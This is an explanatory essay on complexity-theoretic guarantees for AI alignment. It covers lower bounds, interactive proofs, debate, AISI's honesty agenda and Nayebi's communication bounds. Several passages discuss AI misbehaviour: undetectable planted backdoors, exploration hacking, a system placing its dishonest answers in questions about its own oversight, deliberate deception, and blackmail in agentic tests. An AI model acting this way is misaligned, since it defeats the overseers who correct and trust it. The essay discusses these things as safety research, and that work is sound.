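# Complexity-theoretic analysis as a way to establish guarantees about AI systems that do not yet exist

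## What complexity theory can say about a machine nobody has built

Computational complexity theory studies the resources needed to solve a problem, such as time, memory, random bits or messages. AI alignment is the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend. Some alignment researchers use complexity theory to try to prove which guarantees are possible or impossible for AI systems more capable than any that exist.

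Researchers turn to theory because testing covers only the systems at hand. In *Theory and AI Alignment*, the theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson describes progress in alignment as almost entirely empirical. He says the turn to theory comes from a fear that methods supported only by experiments will fail against a superintelligence, a system far beyond human ability. In *Computational Complexity Theory*, part of its research agenda, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) asks for formal guarantees alongside empirical observations.

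A theorem can apply to a system that nobody can run, because it can cover every machine within stated resource limits, regardless of who builds it or how it works inside.

Suppose each of n closed boxes contains a 0 or a 1, and a machine must determine whether any box contains a 1. The machine follows fixed rules and opens boxes one at a time. Any such machine that never answers wrongly must open all n boxes when they all contain 0. If it answered "no" with a box still shut, it would open the same boxes, find the same zeros and answer "no" even if the shut box contained a 1, and that answer would be wrong.

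The argument applies to any machine that meets its conditions, from a pocket calculator to a neural network of any size. Greater intelligence does not help, because a shut box reveals nothing about its contents. The theorem does not cover machines that don't meet its conditions, and these can need fewer look-ups. A machine that is allowed to err can open half the boxes at random and find a lone 1 half the time. A quantum computer that looks into many boxes in superposition needs only about √n look-ups to find a 1 with high probability.

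For most of complexity theory, that class consists of what a Turing machine (the standard mathematical model of a computer) can do with a given amount of time or memory. The mathematician Peter Shor, in *Polynomial-Time Algorithms for Prime Factorization and Discrete Logarithms on a Quantum Computer*, states the assumption that lets this one model represent all hardware: a Turing machine can simulate any physical computing device in a number of steps polynomial in the resources the device uses. This is an unproven claim about physics, and Shor's own work gives a reason to doubt it for quantum devices.

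### The basic vocabulary

A decision problem is a yes-or-no question about an input of some length n, such as whether a list of n entries contains a duplicate. The obvious method compares every pair of entries, which takes n(n−1)/2 comparisons, or 4,950 for a list of 100. Complexity theorists write that this method takes O(n²) steps, meaning that for large enough n, the number of steps stays below some fixed multiple of n². The notation Ω(n²) means that the number stays above some fixed multiple of n².

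Both notations ignore the size of the constant multiple, which can matter a great deal on small inputs. At n = 10, a method that takes 100n² steps needs 10,000 steps, while one that takes 2ⁿ steps needs 1,024. At n = 30, the first method needs 90,000 steps and the second needs more than a billion.

The class P contains the decision problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time, meaning a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of the input length n. Theorists treat P as a stand-in for "efficiently solvable", but it is a rough one, since an algorithm that takes n¹⁰⁰ steps is polynomial and still impractical. Shor calls the division between polynomial and faster growth a compromise between coarseness and precision.

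NP contains the problems whose "yes" answers come with a short witness that a machine can check in polynomial time. Aaronson gives an example close to alignment, which is whether any input makes a given neural network output 1. An input that does so is a witness, and running the network once is enough to check it. A "no" answer has no obvious witness, because a network that reads 100 bits has about 10³⁰ possible inputs. The problem is also NP-hard, which means that a fast general method for it would yield a fast method for every problem in NP. Safety claims tend to be "no" answers, since they assert that no input makes the system do something forbidden.

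Researchers are still investigating whether such claims could have witnesses after all. Paul Christiano, then at the Alignment Research Center, posed a version of the question for a network with 2n input bits and n numerical outputs, in which all-negative output stands for catastrophe. If the outputs of a random network behave like coin flips, each input has a 1 in 2ⁿ chance of giving all negatives, so about 2ⁿ of the 2²ⁿ inputs should be bad. A network with no bad input would be an enormous coincidence. Christiano conjectures that some short, checkable witness always distinguishes such a network from a random one. Aaronson is sceptical because he suspects that a network might have no bad input for reasons too scrambled to express in any short witness.

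PSPACE, which is larger still, contains every problem that a machine can solve with memory that grows polynomially with the input, however long the computation runs. The typical example is deciding which player can win a game of alternating moves. In one such game, the first player sets x to true or false, the opponent then sets y, and the first player wins if a given formula is true. If the formula is "x or y", the first player can win by making x true, but if it is "x equals y", the opponent can win by giving y the opposite value. A game with n such moves has 2ⁿ lines of play, but a machine can check them one at a time and reuse the same memory, so it needs a lot of time but little memory. Designers of debates between AI systems are interested in PSPACE because debates also alternate between move and reply.

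Every problem in P is also in NP, and every problem in NP is also in PSPACE. Nobody has proved that P and PSPACE differ, although almost every theorist believes they do.

A worst-case claim covers every input, while an average-case claim covers inputs drawn from a stated distribution and allows some failures. A problem that is hard in the worst case can be much easier on average. The box problem takes n look-ups in the worst case, but if a coin flip decides the content of each box, a machine finds a 1 after about two look-ups on average. Cryptographers need average-case hardness, because a cipher with a few unbreakable keys and many weak ones protects hardly any of its users.

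The boxes also illustrate an oracle, a black-box subroutine that a machine may query without seeing how it works. Counting queries is far easier than counting steps of computation, so theorists can often prove results in the oracle setting that are only conjectures for ordinary programs. Alignment theorists model a person as a human-judgment oracle, which takes a question and returns an answer in one step.

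Finally, in an interactive proof, a weak verifier questions a powerful prover that it does not trust. Suppose a colour-blind verifier holds two balls, and the prover claims that they differ in colour. The verifier puts the balls behind her back, flips a coin to decide whether to swap them, shows them again and asks whether she swapped them. If the colours differ, the prover answers correctly every time. If they are the same, the prover can only guess, and has less than a one-in-a-million chance of being right twenty times in a row.

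The game has completeness, meaning an honest prover can successfully defend a true claim, and soundness, meaning the verifier can defeat a false one. Soundness holds however powerful the prover is, because if the balls are identical, no prover can tell whether they were swapped. The theorem IP = PSPACE extends this to a huge range of questions. It shows that a verifier with polynomial time and random bits can check any claim in PSPACE by questioning a prover of unlimited ability. This is encouraging for anyone who hopes to supervise a machine cleverer than themselves.

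### Four kinds of result and their limits

An upper bound is a proof that a task can be done within a stated amount of some resource. The proof is usually an algorithm. It doesn't settle whether a better algorithm exists, and it may be a poor guide to resource use at the input sizes people care about.

A recent case from cryptography shows how wide that second gap can be. In November 2026 the AI company Anthropic published a quantum algorithm for certain structured lattice problems, which concern regular grids of points in many dimensions. According to Biometric Update's *NIST plans faster phaseout of quantum-vulnerable cryptography*, the algorithm runs in quasi-polynomial time, which grows faster than any polynomial but far more slowly than an exponential. Two current encryption standards rely on such problems. Yet an independent panel of 21 cryptographers found that, at the key sizes in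 those standards, the attack needs more computing than known attacks. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption* reports that the panel called the scale of the computation "galactic". The algorithm's slower growth makes it faster than older methods only at sizes that nobody uses.

A lower bound is a proof that every method in a stated class needs at least a certain amount of a resource on some inputs. The box argument is one example, and alignment researchers have proved others on how much agents must communicate to agree on a set of objectives. Because a worst-case lower bound concerns only some inputs, it does not establish that typical inputs are hard. It also does not rule out methods that give approximate answers or exploit structure the theorem leaves out.

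Other theorems concern what a process rewards. An equilibrium is a choice of strategies from which no player gains by changing alone. When one child cuts a cake and another picks first, the picker takes the bigger piece, so the cutter does best by cutting evenly, even if neither child cares about fairness. Designers of debate protocols, in which two AI systems argue before a weaker judge, want rules that reward honesty in the same way. But a proof that an equilibrium exists does not show that the players will find it, or that there is no worse equilibrium they could reach instead. AISI notes that the existence proof for one of the players in a recent debate protocol relies on an exponential-time algorithm, and suspects that this is unavoidable.

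A related kind of guarantee, called asymptotic, is that training will meet a specification given enough of certain stated resources, such as data quality, training time and model capacity. For example, as a coin is flipped more times, the share of heads approaches the coin's true bias. For a fair coin, the typical error is known to be five percentage points after 100 flips and half a point after 10,000. An asymptotic guarantee alone doesn't include such a rate, so a developer can't use it to determine whether a particular training run has gone on long enough. It also doesn't protect against bad data, since adding more of the same data would bring the estimate closer to the wrong number.

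Finally, many theorems hold only if some unproved conjecture is true. For example, NP-hardness is a reason to expect a problem to be difficult only if P and NP differ. Aaronson cites 2022 work in which Goldwasser and colleagues argue that, for certain classes of machine-learning model, a developer can plant a backdoor (a hidden trigger for different behaviour) that no efficient test will detect. Their result assumes that two particular mathematical problems are hard, and Aaronson adds that other researchers have since raised technical issues with it.

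The evidence for a hardness conjecture is mostly that capable people have looked for a fast algorithm and failed. This is a somewhat uncomfortable basis for claims about future AI, since a more capable system might find one. Something similar has already happened. In a joint December statement, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) reported that researchers testing unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The flaws lie in the underlying mathematics and, in the companies' words, "have always existed". If a conjecture is disproved, a theorem that assumes it remains valid but no longer provides a guarantee.

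### A precedent from quantum computing

Complexity theory has guided policy on an unbuilt machine at least once. RSA encryption relies on the difficulty of factoring, which here means recovering two large prime numbers from their product. In 1994 Shor presented an algorithm that factors in polynomial time on a quantum computer. It uses interference between quantum states to find how often the powers of a number repeat modulo the product, and computes the factors from that period. According to the lecture paper *Shor's Quantum Factoring Algorithm*, the number of steps grows roughly as the square of the number of digits. Shor wrote at the time that nobody knew how to build such a computer.

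The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) nevertheless began to select replacements for the vulnerable methods in 2015, and assessed 82 candidate algorithms from 25 countries. NIST (2024) then released three standards built on mathematical problems that it expects to resist both ordinary and quantum computers. In October 2026 it announced plans to deprecate the vulnerable methods after 2030 and disallow them after 2035, and in December it promised a faster schedule. As MeriTalk's *NIST Finalizes Post-Quantum Road Map as Agencies Face 2030 Deadlines* notes, a quantum computer able to break the vulnerable methods still does not exist. But past transitions have taken 10 to 20 years, and an adversary can store encrypted traffic now and read it once such a computer exists.

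This worked because the machine had an agreed mathematical model. Physicists disagreed about whether anyone could build a quantum computer, and Shor himself listed imprecision and outside disturbance as formidable obstacles. They had much less to dispute about what the machine would do if it worked. Several formal definitions of a quantum computer described machines that could solve the same problems in polynomial time, so the result did not depend on any one design.

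The model left open how many qubits and how much time a real machine would need, and estimates of both have changed greatly. *Brief introduction to post-quantum cryptography in industrial applications* (2026) lists an estimate of about 20 million physical qubits, the hardware units of a quantum computer, to break a standard 2,048-bit RSA key in eight hours. A newer design would need fewer than 100,000, but *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026) cautions that this design assumes much more demanding connections between qubits and would run for nearly a month.

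### Whether future AI has an agreed model

Standard models of computation already cover the raw computing power of future AI. An advanced AI system will presumably run on digital chips, which a Turing machine can simulate with a polynomial slowdown. If it runs on a quantum computer instead, a standard model covers that too. Any particular system has a fixed size, while complexity theory describes how the time and memory a computation needs grow as its input grows without limit. Shor addressed the same objection about ordinary computers, whose memory is also finite, by answering that treating them as fixed-size machines is technically correct but not particularly useful.

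This is enough for theorems that cover all machines. A lower bound on look-ups or messages applies even to a superintelligence, and the ball game is sound whatever the prover's motives or training. Proving that a machine will behave well requires more. Shor could analyse his algorithm because he had written it, but nobody writes the algorithm that training produces. To prove that such an algorithm will answer honestly, a theorist must assume something about what training finds.

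The task also lacks a model. "Find the factors of N" has an exact meaning, but Aaronson observes that nobody has a mathematical statement of "this AI will be nice and will do what I want". Theorems such as IP = PSPACE require one, he notes, and he asks whether writing it isn't 90 per cent of the problem. More complexity theory alone seems unlikely to resolve this, because the theory applies only once the claim has been stated mathematically.

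The other gap is that the human-judgment oracle is an idealisation of real people. AISI warns that real judges' biases are highly correlated, both over time and between judges. This correlation weakens repetition, the standard remedy for error in an interactive proof. Repetition works in the coloured-ball example because the twenty coin flips are independent, but consulting twenty judges who share a blind spot provides little more assurance than consulting one.

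AISI treats these gaps as work to do. It hopes that some intuitive idea in AI security can be formally defined, as information was after entropy gave engineers a way to measure it. One candidate is honesty, which AISI wants to separate from correctness so that a guarantee could cover a system's genuine best guess on a question with no perfect answer. Its proposed definition would require that no small circuit can tell the system's correct runs from its incorrect ones noticeably better than chance. If errors were deliberate, something simple could presumably detect them. AISI calls this definition an initial guess.

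## Proof before building, or evidence from the models we have

Researchers disagree about whether to develop guarantees before anyone builds more capable AI systems or to learn what they can from existing ones. Both approaches are difficult because researchers can't test a theory against a system that doesn't exist yet, as a scientist normally would, or watch the system fail and fix it, as an engineer would with a prototype.

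An experimenter can study a current AI model, but then needs a reason to believe that a more capable system would behave in the same way. A theorist who proves something about a mathematical model of the future system similarly needs a reason to believe that the real one will fit it. Researchers could wait for the real system, but its first serious failure might leave no chance to try again.

### The case for proof first

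Aran Nayebi, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, posted the first version of *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* in February 2025. He argued that generally capable AI systems did not yet exist and nobody could simulate them, so researchers needed theory to establish when guarantees about such systems hold, and even what those guarantees are.

Engineers often rely on simulation when they can't test the real thing. A bridge designer can simulate a load on a bridge because engineers know how steel behaves. But a faithful simulation of a generally capable AI system would have to do whatever the system does, so building the simulation would more or less mean building the system.

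In slides for the AAAI conference in January 2026, Nayebi also objected that most current alignment approaches target one family of models, such as large language models, or even specific features within a single model, and have hardly any theoretical guarantees. A fix for one model's jailbreaks (prompts that get around its safety training) might be useless for a successor with a different design.

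Nayebi also criticises other theorists. In the conference version of the paper, Nayebi (2026) acknowledges that earlier work on debate provides formal guarantees, but notes that these guarantees depend on a correct and unbiased human judge. He wants results that need as few assumptions as possible, so that they apply to many methods at once.

The agents in Nayebi's own model reason perfectly, have unlimited computing power, exchange messages without noise and face no adversary. Theorists often make such assumptions to show that a task is possible, and critics can object that real conditions are worse. Nayebi uses them to show that a task is hard, proving that even these agents must exchange an amount of information that grows with the numbers of objectives and agents. If alignment is hard for them, he argues, practical settings "can only be harder".

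If a developer tries to align a model with hundreds of objectives and fails, the failure doesn't show whether the objectives or a poor method was the cause. A lower bound rules out every method in its class, including ones nobody has invented. Nayebi concludes from his bounds that developers shouldn't try to encode all human values and should concentrate oversight where failure would matter most.

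### Why AISI proposes asymptotic guarantees

AISI's alignment team took a position between proof and testing in a May 2025 post, *UK AISI's Alignment Team: Research Agenda*. The team says that no known technical method is reliable beyond artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human-level ability across most tasks. Tests on current models may provide too little evidence about such systems, and full formal verification, a proof that a particular program meets its specification, may be too hard to achieve. For a neural network, even deciding whether any input makes it output 1 is NP-hard.

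An asymptotic guarantee, a proof that training will meet a specification given enough resources, is easier because it concerns the training process. The theorist does not have to work out what billions of learned numbers do or know in advance which network training will produce, so the guarantee can cover a system that nobody has trained yet.

The developer still has to show that a real training run gets close to the result in the theorem, and AISI wants both experiments and further theory for this. The team expects the guarantee to be one part of a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a given system is safe enough for a given use. Tests of the system's behaviour and studies of its internal workings would supply other parts.

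The team chose honesty, at least in some domains, as its first specification. A deceptive system could hide any other safety problem. People could ask an honest system whether a proposed action would cause harm, and could let it do alignment research without worrying that it would sabotage the results. The team considers honesty easier to define precisely than other aspects of alignment, although its formal definition is still a first attempt. The team also accepts that honesty isn't sufficient, since an honest AI can make mistakes in its research.

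AISI also wants to turn gaps in its safety arguments into well-defined problems in existing fields, such as complexity theory, game theory and learning theory. Specialists could then work on them in parallel without first mastering the whole of alignment. The team estimates that existing problems alone could occupy ten times as many theorists as now work on alignment.

AISI admits that it is far from being able to build a safety case on asymptotic guarantees. One obstacle is the obfuscated argument, a false argument split into steps so that finding the flaw would take either debater too much computation. The team says that, because of this problem, theory predicts debate training will not converge even to approximate honesty.

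Even if theorists solved that problem, they would face another, because learning theory usually guarantees success on all but a small fraction of cases. A system that answers honestly 99.99 per cent of the time will give about 100 dishonest answers in a million requests. If these occur at random, most may concern trivial matters. But a system that could choose where to fail might put all 100 into answers about its own oversight, with the same success rate. Safety researchers have to consider this possibility, which standard learning theory excludes by assuming that failures follow the distribution of the data.

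The team suggests averaging over many outputs, so that no single response takes effect. This could dilute an occasional dishonest answer, but it would do little against a system that singled out a request and gave it the same dishonest answer every time. AISI says high-stakes uses, where one dishonest answer could cause harm, still need a robust solution.

### The case for starting with existing models

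In *Core views on AI safety* (2023), the AI company Anthropic argued for experiments on the grounds that science and engineering rarely advance quickly without close contact with the object of study. It said that the range of possible AI systems, failures and remedies is too large to explore by theory alone, and that a theorist who tries could easily prepare for problems that never arise and miss large ones that do.

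Anthropic gave an example of each mistake from the history of neural networks. A network learns by adjusting its parameters in small steps that reduce its error. Large networks learn very well this way, although researchers long assumed on theoretical grounds that they might get stuck in local minima, where no small step reduces the error but much lower error is possible elsewhere, and that this would prevent them from learning. Adversarial examples, which are inputs with tiny changes that make a network err badly, turned out to be widespread, and few people had expected them.

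The story about local minima bears on AISI's programme. The team acknowledges that learning theory can show when training will come close to the best result only if the problem is convex, which roughly means that the landscape is a single bowl with no hollows to get stuck in. Neural networks don't satisfy this condition but learn well anyway, so the missing proof might matter less than theorists fear. But success on ordinary tasks shows only that training finds solutions that score well, not that those solutions are honest when a dishonest one would score just as well.

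Experiments have also corrected theory within alignment. AISI itself credits experiments with exposing the problem of obfuscated arguments in debate. The theorem behind the debate proposal covered only idealised debaters.

Instead of waiting for a dangerous trait such as deception to appear by itself, researchers can deliberately train a model to have it, then test which remedies remove it. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment stress-testing team, calls these models, known as model organisms, "a testing ground for iteration" in Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*. AISI proposes a demanding version of this test, in which a red team instils misaligned goals using data and methods of its choice, and other researchers apply the remedy without knowing what the red team did. Even then, a planted trait may be easier or harder to remove than one that arose during normal training.

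Anthropic also argued that debate and several other safety methods work only on large models, so researchers can't properly test them on small ones. Large models also differ qualitatively from small ones and sometimes change in sudden, unpredictable ways. On this view, each new generation lets researchers test ideas they could previously only discuss, and what they learn helps them prepare for the next.

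The obvious weakness of evidence from current models is that the next generation might fail in a new way. Anthropic conceded that some problems might appear only once AI systems can understand their place in the world, deceive people or develop strategies that people don't understand. It also conceded that the most pessimistic scenarios could look like optimistic ones until very powerful systems exist. In that case, experimenters could collect years of reassuring results and learn of the problem only from a system powerful enough to cause a catastrophe.

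Anthropic's main hope for telling these scenarios apart was mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer a neural network into algorithms that people can understand. If researchers could read a model's reasoning directly, it would be harder for a deceptive model to pass by behaving well. AISI considers it unclear whether interpretability will scale enough for researchers to understand advanced models sufficiently.

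Researchers at Anthropic have since reported good results on current models but still regard the larger problem as open. Hubinger described most current language models as "pretty well aligned" in his November 2025 post *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*. In *Alignment is not solved*, published in January 2026, his colleague Jan Leike wrote that agentic misalignment had fallen to essentially zero from Claude Sonnet 4.5 onwards. Agentic misalignment means harmful actions, such as blackmail, by a model pursuing a task on its own.

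This is real progress on a failure that researchers found by running models, and the kind we would expect from Anthropic's 2023 argument. It's less clear how much we can infer from it about other failures. Developers who see a problem in a test will work on the model until the problem goes away, so a score of zero may mean they have removed the underlying tendency, or only that the model no longer shows it in that test.

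### Do the systems still not exist?

The argument for proof before building starts from the premise that the systems in question do not yet exist, and AI has changed a great deal since Nayebi made that argument. Models could already answer difficult questions at the time. In *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025 Opening Remarks* (2025), Adam Gleave of the research organisation FAR.AI described a benchmark on which models did little better than guessing in April 2023. They began to reach expert level in January 2025, and the latest models scored 90 per cent or more by the end of that year.

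In early 2025, models could not work alone for long. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, estimates how long a task can be, in a skilled person's working time, before a model fails at it more than half the time. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR put this at about an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in the same month as the first version of Nayebi's paper. By May 2026, in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR put it at 16 hours or more for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, and warned that its current tasks can't reliably measure anything longer.

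AI systems have also begun to contribute original research. Anthropic credits Claude with finding the theoretical weakness in lattice-based encryption that the company announced in November 2026. If "generally capable" means able to do long stretches of skilled work, the premise of early 2025 is now much weaker. Researchers can run such systems and observe how they fail. In *AI in 2025*, Gleave (2025) lists deception and emergent misalignment among the problems that became increasingly visible that year. Emergent misalignment occurs when training on a narrow task produces harmful behaviour elsewhere.

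We do not yet have AI systems whose work experts can't check. Cryptographers examined the lattice attack and found it impractical at the key sizes in use. Mathematics is unusually easy to check because specialists largely agree on what counts as a correct argument. A system's advice on which research to pursue, or its plan for supervising its own successor, would be much harder to check.

Leike draws a similar line. He says researchers are still doing alignment "on easy mode", since they can read and understand what models produce. They rely on this when they create training data, review transcripts and judge whether a model has improved. If they couldn't understand a model's actions, he writes, they would be trying to raise a score on a test they couldn't look at and didn't fully trust. He also reports little progress on "hard fuzzy tasks", which lack a clear right answer. Theorists design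 debate for these conditions, since a judge who could check an answer directly wouldn't need two debaters.

The premise therefore holds only in a narrower form, and perhaps not for long. Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist at OpenAI, wrote in September 2026 that he strongly expected the current speed of progress to continue into recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems increasingly drive their own development. He thought that, on the current path, the next few years would probably bring jumps in capability at least as large as the recent ones. OpenAI benefits from high expectations, although Pachocki combined his forecast with a call for extreme caution and said the company would hold back further scaling if needed.

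If Pachocki is right, experimenters will have less time to study one generation of models before the next arrives, and theorists will have less time to finish their proofs. Safety might also have to improve faster to keep the risk constant. In *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), the theoretical computer scientist Boaz Barak observes that more capable models have also been better aligned on several measures, including compliance with their written specifications. But he judges the improvement too small to match the higher stakes, and he considers adversarial robustness unsolved.

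The abstract of the 2026 version of Nayebi's paper no longer includes the statement that such systems do not yet exist, but the paper still presents its results as an "ideal benchmark, before we build and deploy capable agents". His lower bounds on communication apply whether or not a system has been built. With existing systems, researchers can also measure how much communication a real model needs and compare it with the theoretical minimum.

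### The points in dispute

Both sides see value in the other's methods. Anthropic said in 2023 that theory has a place in AI safety and that good experiments often make better theory possible, while AISI plans experiments to check whether its theorems apply to real models. They disagree on how much a proof can establish about an untested system.

The case for relying on hardness proofs depends on Nayebi's claim that practice can only be harder than his model. Replacing perfect reasoners with ordinary people won't make a given task easier, but real tasks might be easier than those in the theorem. Nayebi's general lower bound shows that some objectives and starting beliefs force the agents to exchange a great deal of information, and developers may seldom meet such cases. He accepts that alignment is tractable in principle if developers limit their objectives and exploit the structure of the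 task. His theorem does not establish how much structure real tasks have.

For debate, the dispute is whether training will reach the equilibrium that a proof describes. AISI is particularly concerned about exploration hacking, in which a model deliberately avoids certain actions during training so that they can't be reinforced. Two debaters who held back in this way could settle on strategies that are not an equilibrium, and a theorem about equilibria would then not apply to them.

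Human judges add a further difficulty, because their errors may be systematic. In a comment on AISI's agenda, one reader asked whether any human error is not systematic if you model people in enough detail. He suggested that such a broad notion is too hard to formalise before applying it, and that researchers need to study how to build it up safely or obtain it from other learned processes. The team replied that a protocol needn't describe the errors in detail. Its designers can assume that people are wrong on some unknown small fraction of questions, and have the protocol report uncertainty whenever errors on that fraction could reverse the answer. This is a weaker assumption than that judges are unbiased, but the team agrees that it is still a big one.

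It is also unclear how many of these assumptions researchers can test today. AISI hopes that a theoretical argument can sometimes explain why a method would work beyond tasks that people can supervise, leaving only an assumption that experimenters can check on ordinary tasks. A good candidate is stability, which means that small errors in an argument's subclaims do not change its conclusion. Experimenters can test this by slightly changing the answers that people or AI systems give within an argument and seeing whether the conclusion changes.

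Other tests need a substitute for a system that knows more than its judge. In sandwiching, researchers test whether a person working with a model can match the answers of someone with more expertise. If so, the oversight method has worked for a person who couldn't have judged the task as well alone. But sandwiching requires tasks for which such an expert exists, and AISI warns that tasks people can easily oversee may be unusually favourable to alignment methods and so hide how they fail.

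## Limits that would bind any alignment method

Nayebi treats alignment as a communication problem. People and AI systems each know things the others don't, and they exchange messages until they have nearly the same expectations about every objective that matters. If they must exchange at least a certain number of bits to reach agreement, no training method or form of oversight that fits this framework can use fewer.

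### Agreement without a shared starting point

The model goes back to a 1976 theorem by the game theorist Robert Aumann about Bayesian agents, who assign a probability to each way the world might be and update these probabilities correctly as they learn. Suppose Alice and Bob start with the same probabilities, called a common prior, and then see different evidence about tomorrow's weather. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) explains that if their estimates of the chance of rain are common knowledge, the estimates must be equal. Common knowledge means that each knows both estimates, knows that the other knows them, and so on indefinitely.

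Aumann left open how much Alice and Bob would have to say to reach agreement. Telling each other everything they know might take far too long. Aaronson proved in *The Complexity of Agreement* that two agents with a common prior can agree within ε, with high probability, by exchanging about 1/ε² bits. If they accept a probability δ of failure, Nayebi takes from this work a bound of about 1/(δε²) messages. Neither bound depends on how much the agents know. With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.1, the second is 100,000 messages, ignoring constants.

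Both theorems depend heavily on the common prior. If Alice knows that Bob started from the same beliefs as her, a surprising estimate from him must mean that he has seen something she hasn't, so she revises her own. But his estimate may contain no new evidence if he started from different beliefs.

Nayebi argues that we can't expect an AI system to share a prior with every person on every task, since even two people are unlikely to. He therefore doesn't assume a shared prior, and measures how far apart the agents' priors are with a quantity called the prior distance, ν. For two agents, ν is the sum over all states of the absolute difference between their probabilities. If Alice gives rain a 60 per cent chance and Bob gives it 35 per cent, they differ by 0.25 on both rain and no rain, so ν is 0.5.

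### How the agents exchange information

The model has N agents, including at least one person and one AI system, and M objectives. Each objective has D possible states of the world and a score between 0 and 1 for each state. *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* maps this onto current training with human feedback. A state would be a prompt together with the AI system's response, the objectives might include helpfulness and privacy, and the messages would be people's ratings and preferences.

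Suppose a coding agent called Rob wants to delete a file. Alice knows that the file has a backup, and Rob knows that no program uses it. Each of these could have been true or false, so there are four possible states. Deleting the file scores 1 if both are true and 0 otherwise. Alice thinks there is an even chance that some program uses the file, so she sends Rob an expected score of 0.5. She would have sent 0 if there were no backup, so Rob can rule out both states without one. He now expects a score of 1 and sends that to Alice, who can then rule out the states in which a program uses the file.

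Nayebi says the agents agree when, on every objective, any two agents' expected scores differ by at most ε with probability greater than 1 − δ. Each agent calculates its expected scores from its own prior. Nayebi also assumes that every agent knows which states the others could tell apart at the start, which is how Rob could interpret Alice's 0.5.

All the agents use the same scoring function and disagree only about the state, so a theorist has to represent a conflict between two people's values as uncertainty about the state, for instance about which of them is right. The criterion also doesn't require the agents to be right, so an AI system and its overseer could agree on a badly wrong score and still count as aligned. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* lists it as an open question when the estimate that agents agree on is approximately correct.

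Nayebi presents several earlier proposals as special cases of his model, so he regards the model's limits as applying to any alignment method. Debate fits the model less closely than some of the others. He describes it as requiring two debaters to agree exactly, but debaters in a zero-sum game are trying to win, and only the judge has to reach a conclusion.

### The lower bound for every protocol

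For some objectives and starting beliefs, every protocol needs Ω(MN² log(1/ε)) bits, where a protocol is any set of rules about who sends what and when. This general lower bound holds even if the agents have unlimited computing power.

The first version of *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2025) proves the bound with a simple example. Each agent holds a private number, chosen at random from a large range, and the objective depends on the total. Alice knows her own number but needs to learn roughly what Rob's is. With t bits, Rob can tell her which of 2ᵗ parts of the range contains his number. To narrow it to a hundredth of the range, he needs log₂(100), or about 6.6 bits. As with the closed boxes, greater intelligence doesn't help. The agents share a prior, so the bound doesn't depend on their starting from different beliefs.

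Each additional objective has its own set of random numbers, so the number of bits required grows in proportion to M. With two agents, three objectives and ε = 0.01, the formula gives 3 × 4 × 6.6, or about 80 bits, ignoring the constant factor that the notation hides. With 2³⁰ objectives (about a billion), it gives about 29 billion bits. A fast network connection can carry that much, 3.6 gigabytes, in under a minute. A person answering one yes-or-no question every second, nonstop, would need about 900 years to supply it.

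Nayebi concludes that encoding all human values is "inherently intractable", but this depends on how many values there are. For 1,000 objectives the formula gives about 27,000 bits, roughly a page of plain text. The number of bits becomes prohibitive only if the number of objectives is enormous, as in Nayebi's illustration, which has a separate objective for every state of the world. The objectives also have to be unrelated, as they are in the proof, so that learning about one reveals nothing about the others, and the theorem doesn't show that human values are unrelated in this way.

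The N² in the formula is harder to defend. The proof shows that each pair of agents needs about log(1/ε) bits and then adds up the pairs, but one message can serve many pairs. In the example with private numbers, every agent could send a rounded version of its number to a coordinator, who would add them up and send everyone the total. For 100 agents and ε = 0.01, this takes fewer than 3,000 bits per objective, while adding up all 4,950 pairs gives about 33,000. The difference grows with the number of agents, because the coordinator's method needs only about N log(N/ε) bits. The example does show that the number of bits must grow with N, since each agent has to reveal something about its number, but it doesn't show growth with N². The two-agent figures aren't affected.

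### When the number of states matters

The number of states, D, doesn't appear in the general lower bound. Nayebi gets larger bounds by considering fewer protocols. For "smooth" protocols, in which the agents' beliefs end up substantially closer together than they began, the bound becomes Ω(MN²(ν + log(1/ε))). The change is small because ν is at most 1 in the theorem, while log₂(1/ε) is 6.6 in the example.

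The much larger bound Ω(MN²(Dν + log(1/ε))) applies to a narrower class of protocols, in which each bit of a message can change the relative likelihood of two states by at most a fixed factor. Nayebi considers this realistic because agents typically revise their beliefs gradually. The agents must also construct a common prior before they try to agree, using a particular set of equations from the economists Ziv Hellman and Dov Samet. The agents' initial knowledge must connect all the states in a single network, where a link joins two states that some agent can't tell apart, and removing any link must split the network in two.

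Suppose again that there are two agents and three objectives, and that each objective has 2²⁰ states (about a million), the number of combinations of 20 yes-or-no facts. With ν = 0.5, the bound is about 6.3 million bits instead of 80.

Agents who don't have to follow these rules need far fewer bits. An agent can name any one of 2²⁰ states in 20 bits, so it can report everything it knows about the state in at most 20 bits. Alice and Rob could therefore tell each other all they know about all three objectives in 120 bits. Even if they had to send noisy bits and repeat each one 100 times, they would need only 12,000, so gradual updating alone wouldn't bring the total into the millions. The factor of D seems to come mainly from the required way of constructing a common prior, rather than from how much the agents need to learn from each other.

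### How the agents can reach agreement

A lower bound would be of little interest if agreement were impossible, so Nayebi gives an algorithm and proves that it brings the agents to agreement after O(MN²D + M³N⁷/(ε²δ²)) messages.

The algorithm handles one objective at a time. The agents pass their expectations around a network so that each message reaches everyone. According to a lemma in the paper, while they disagree, at least one agent can rule out some states about every N messages. This can happen only about ND times before their remaining beliefs are compatible with a common prior, which is where the MN²D comes from.

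The agents then adopt that prior and follow Aaronson's method. To limit the total risk of failure across all pairs and all objectives, Nayebi divides δ by N² and by M. Since the number of messages depends on 1/δ², this multiplies the number of messages by N⁴M². Nayebi proves the same bound even for agents who say only whether their estimates are "high", "medium" or "low" compared with what an observer of the conversation would expect.

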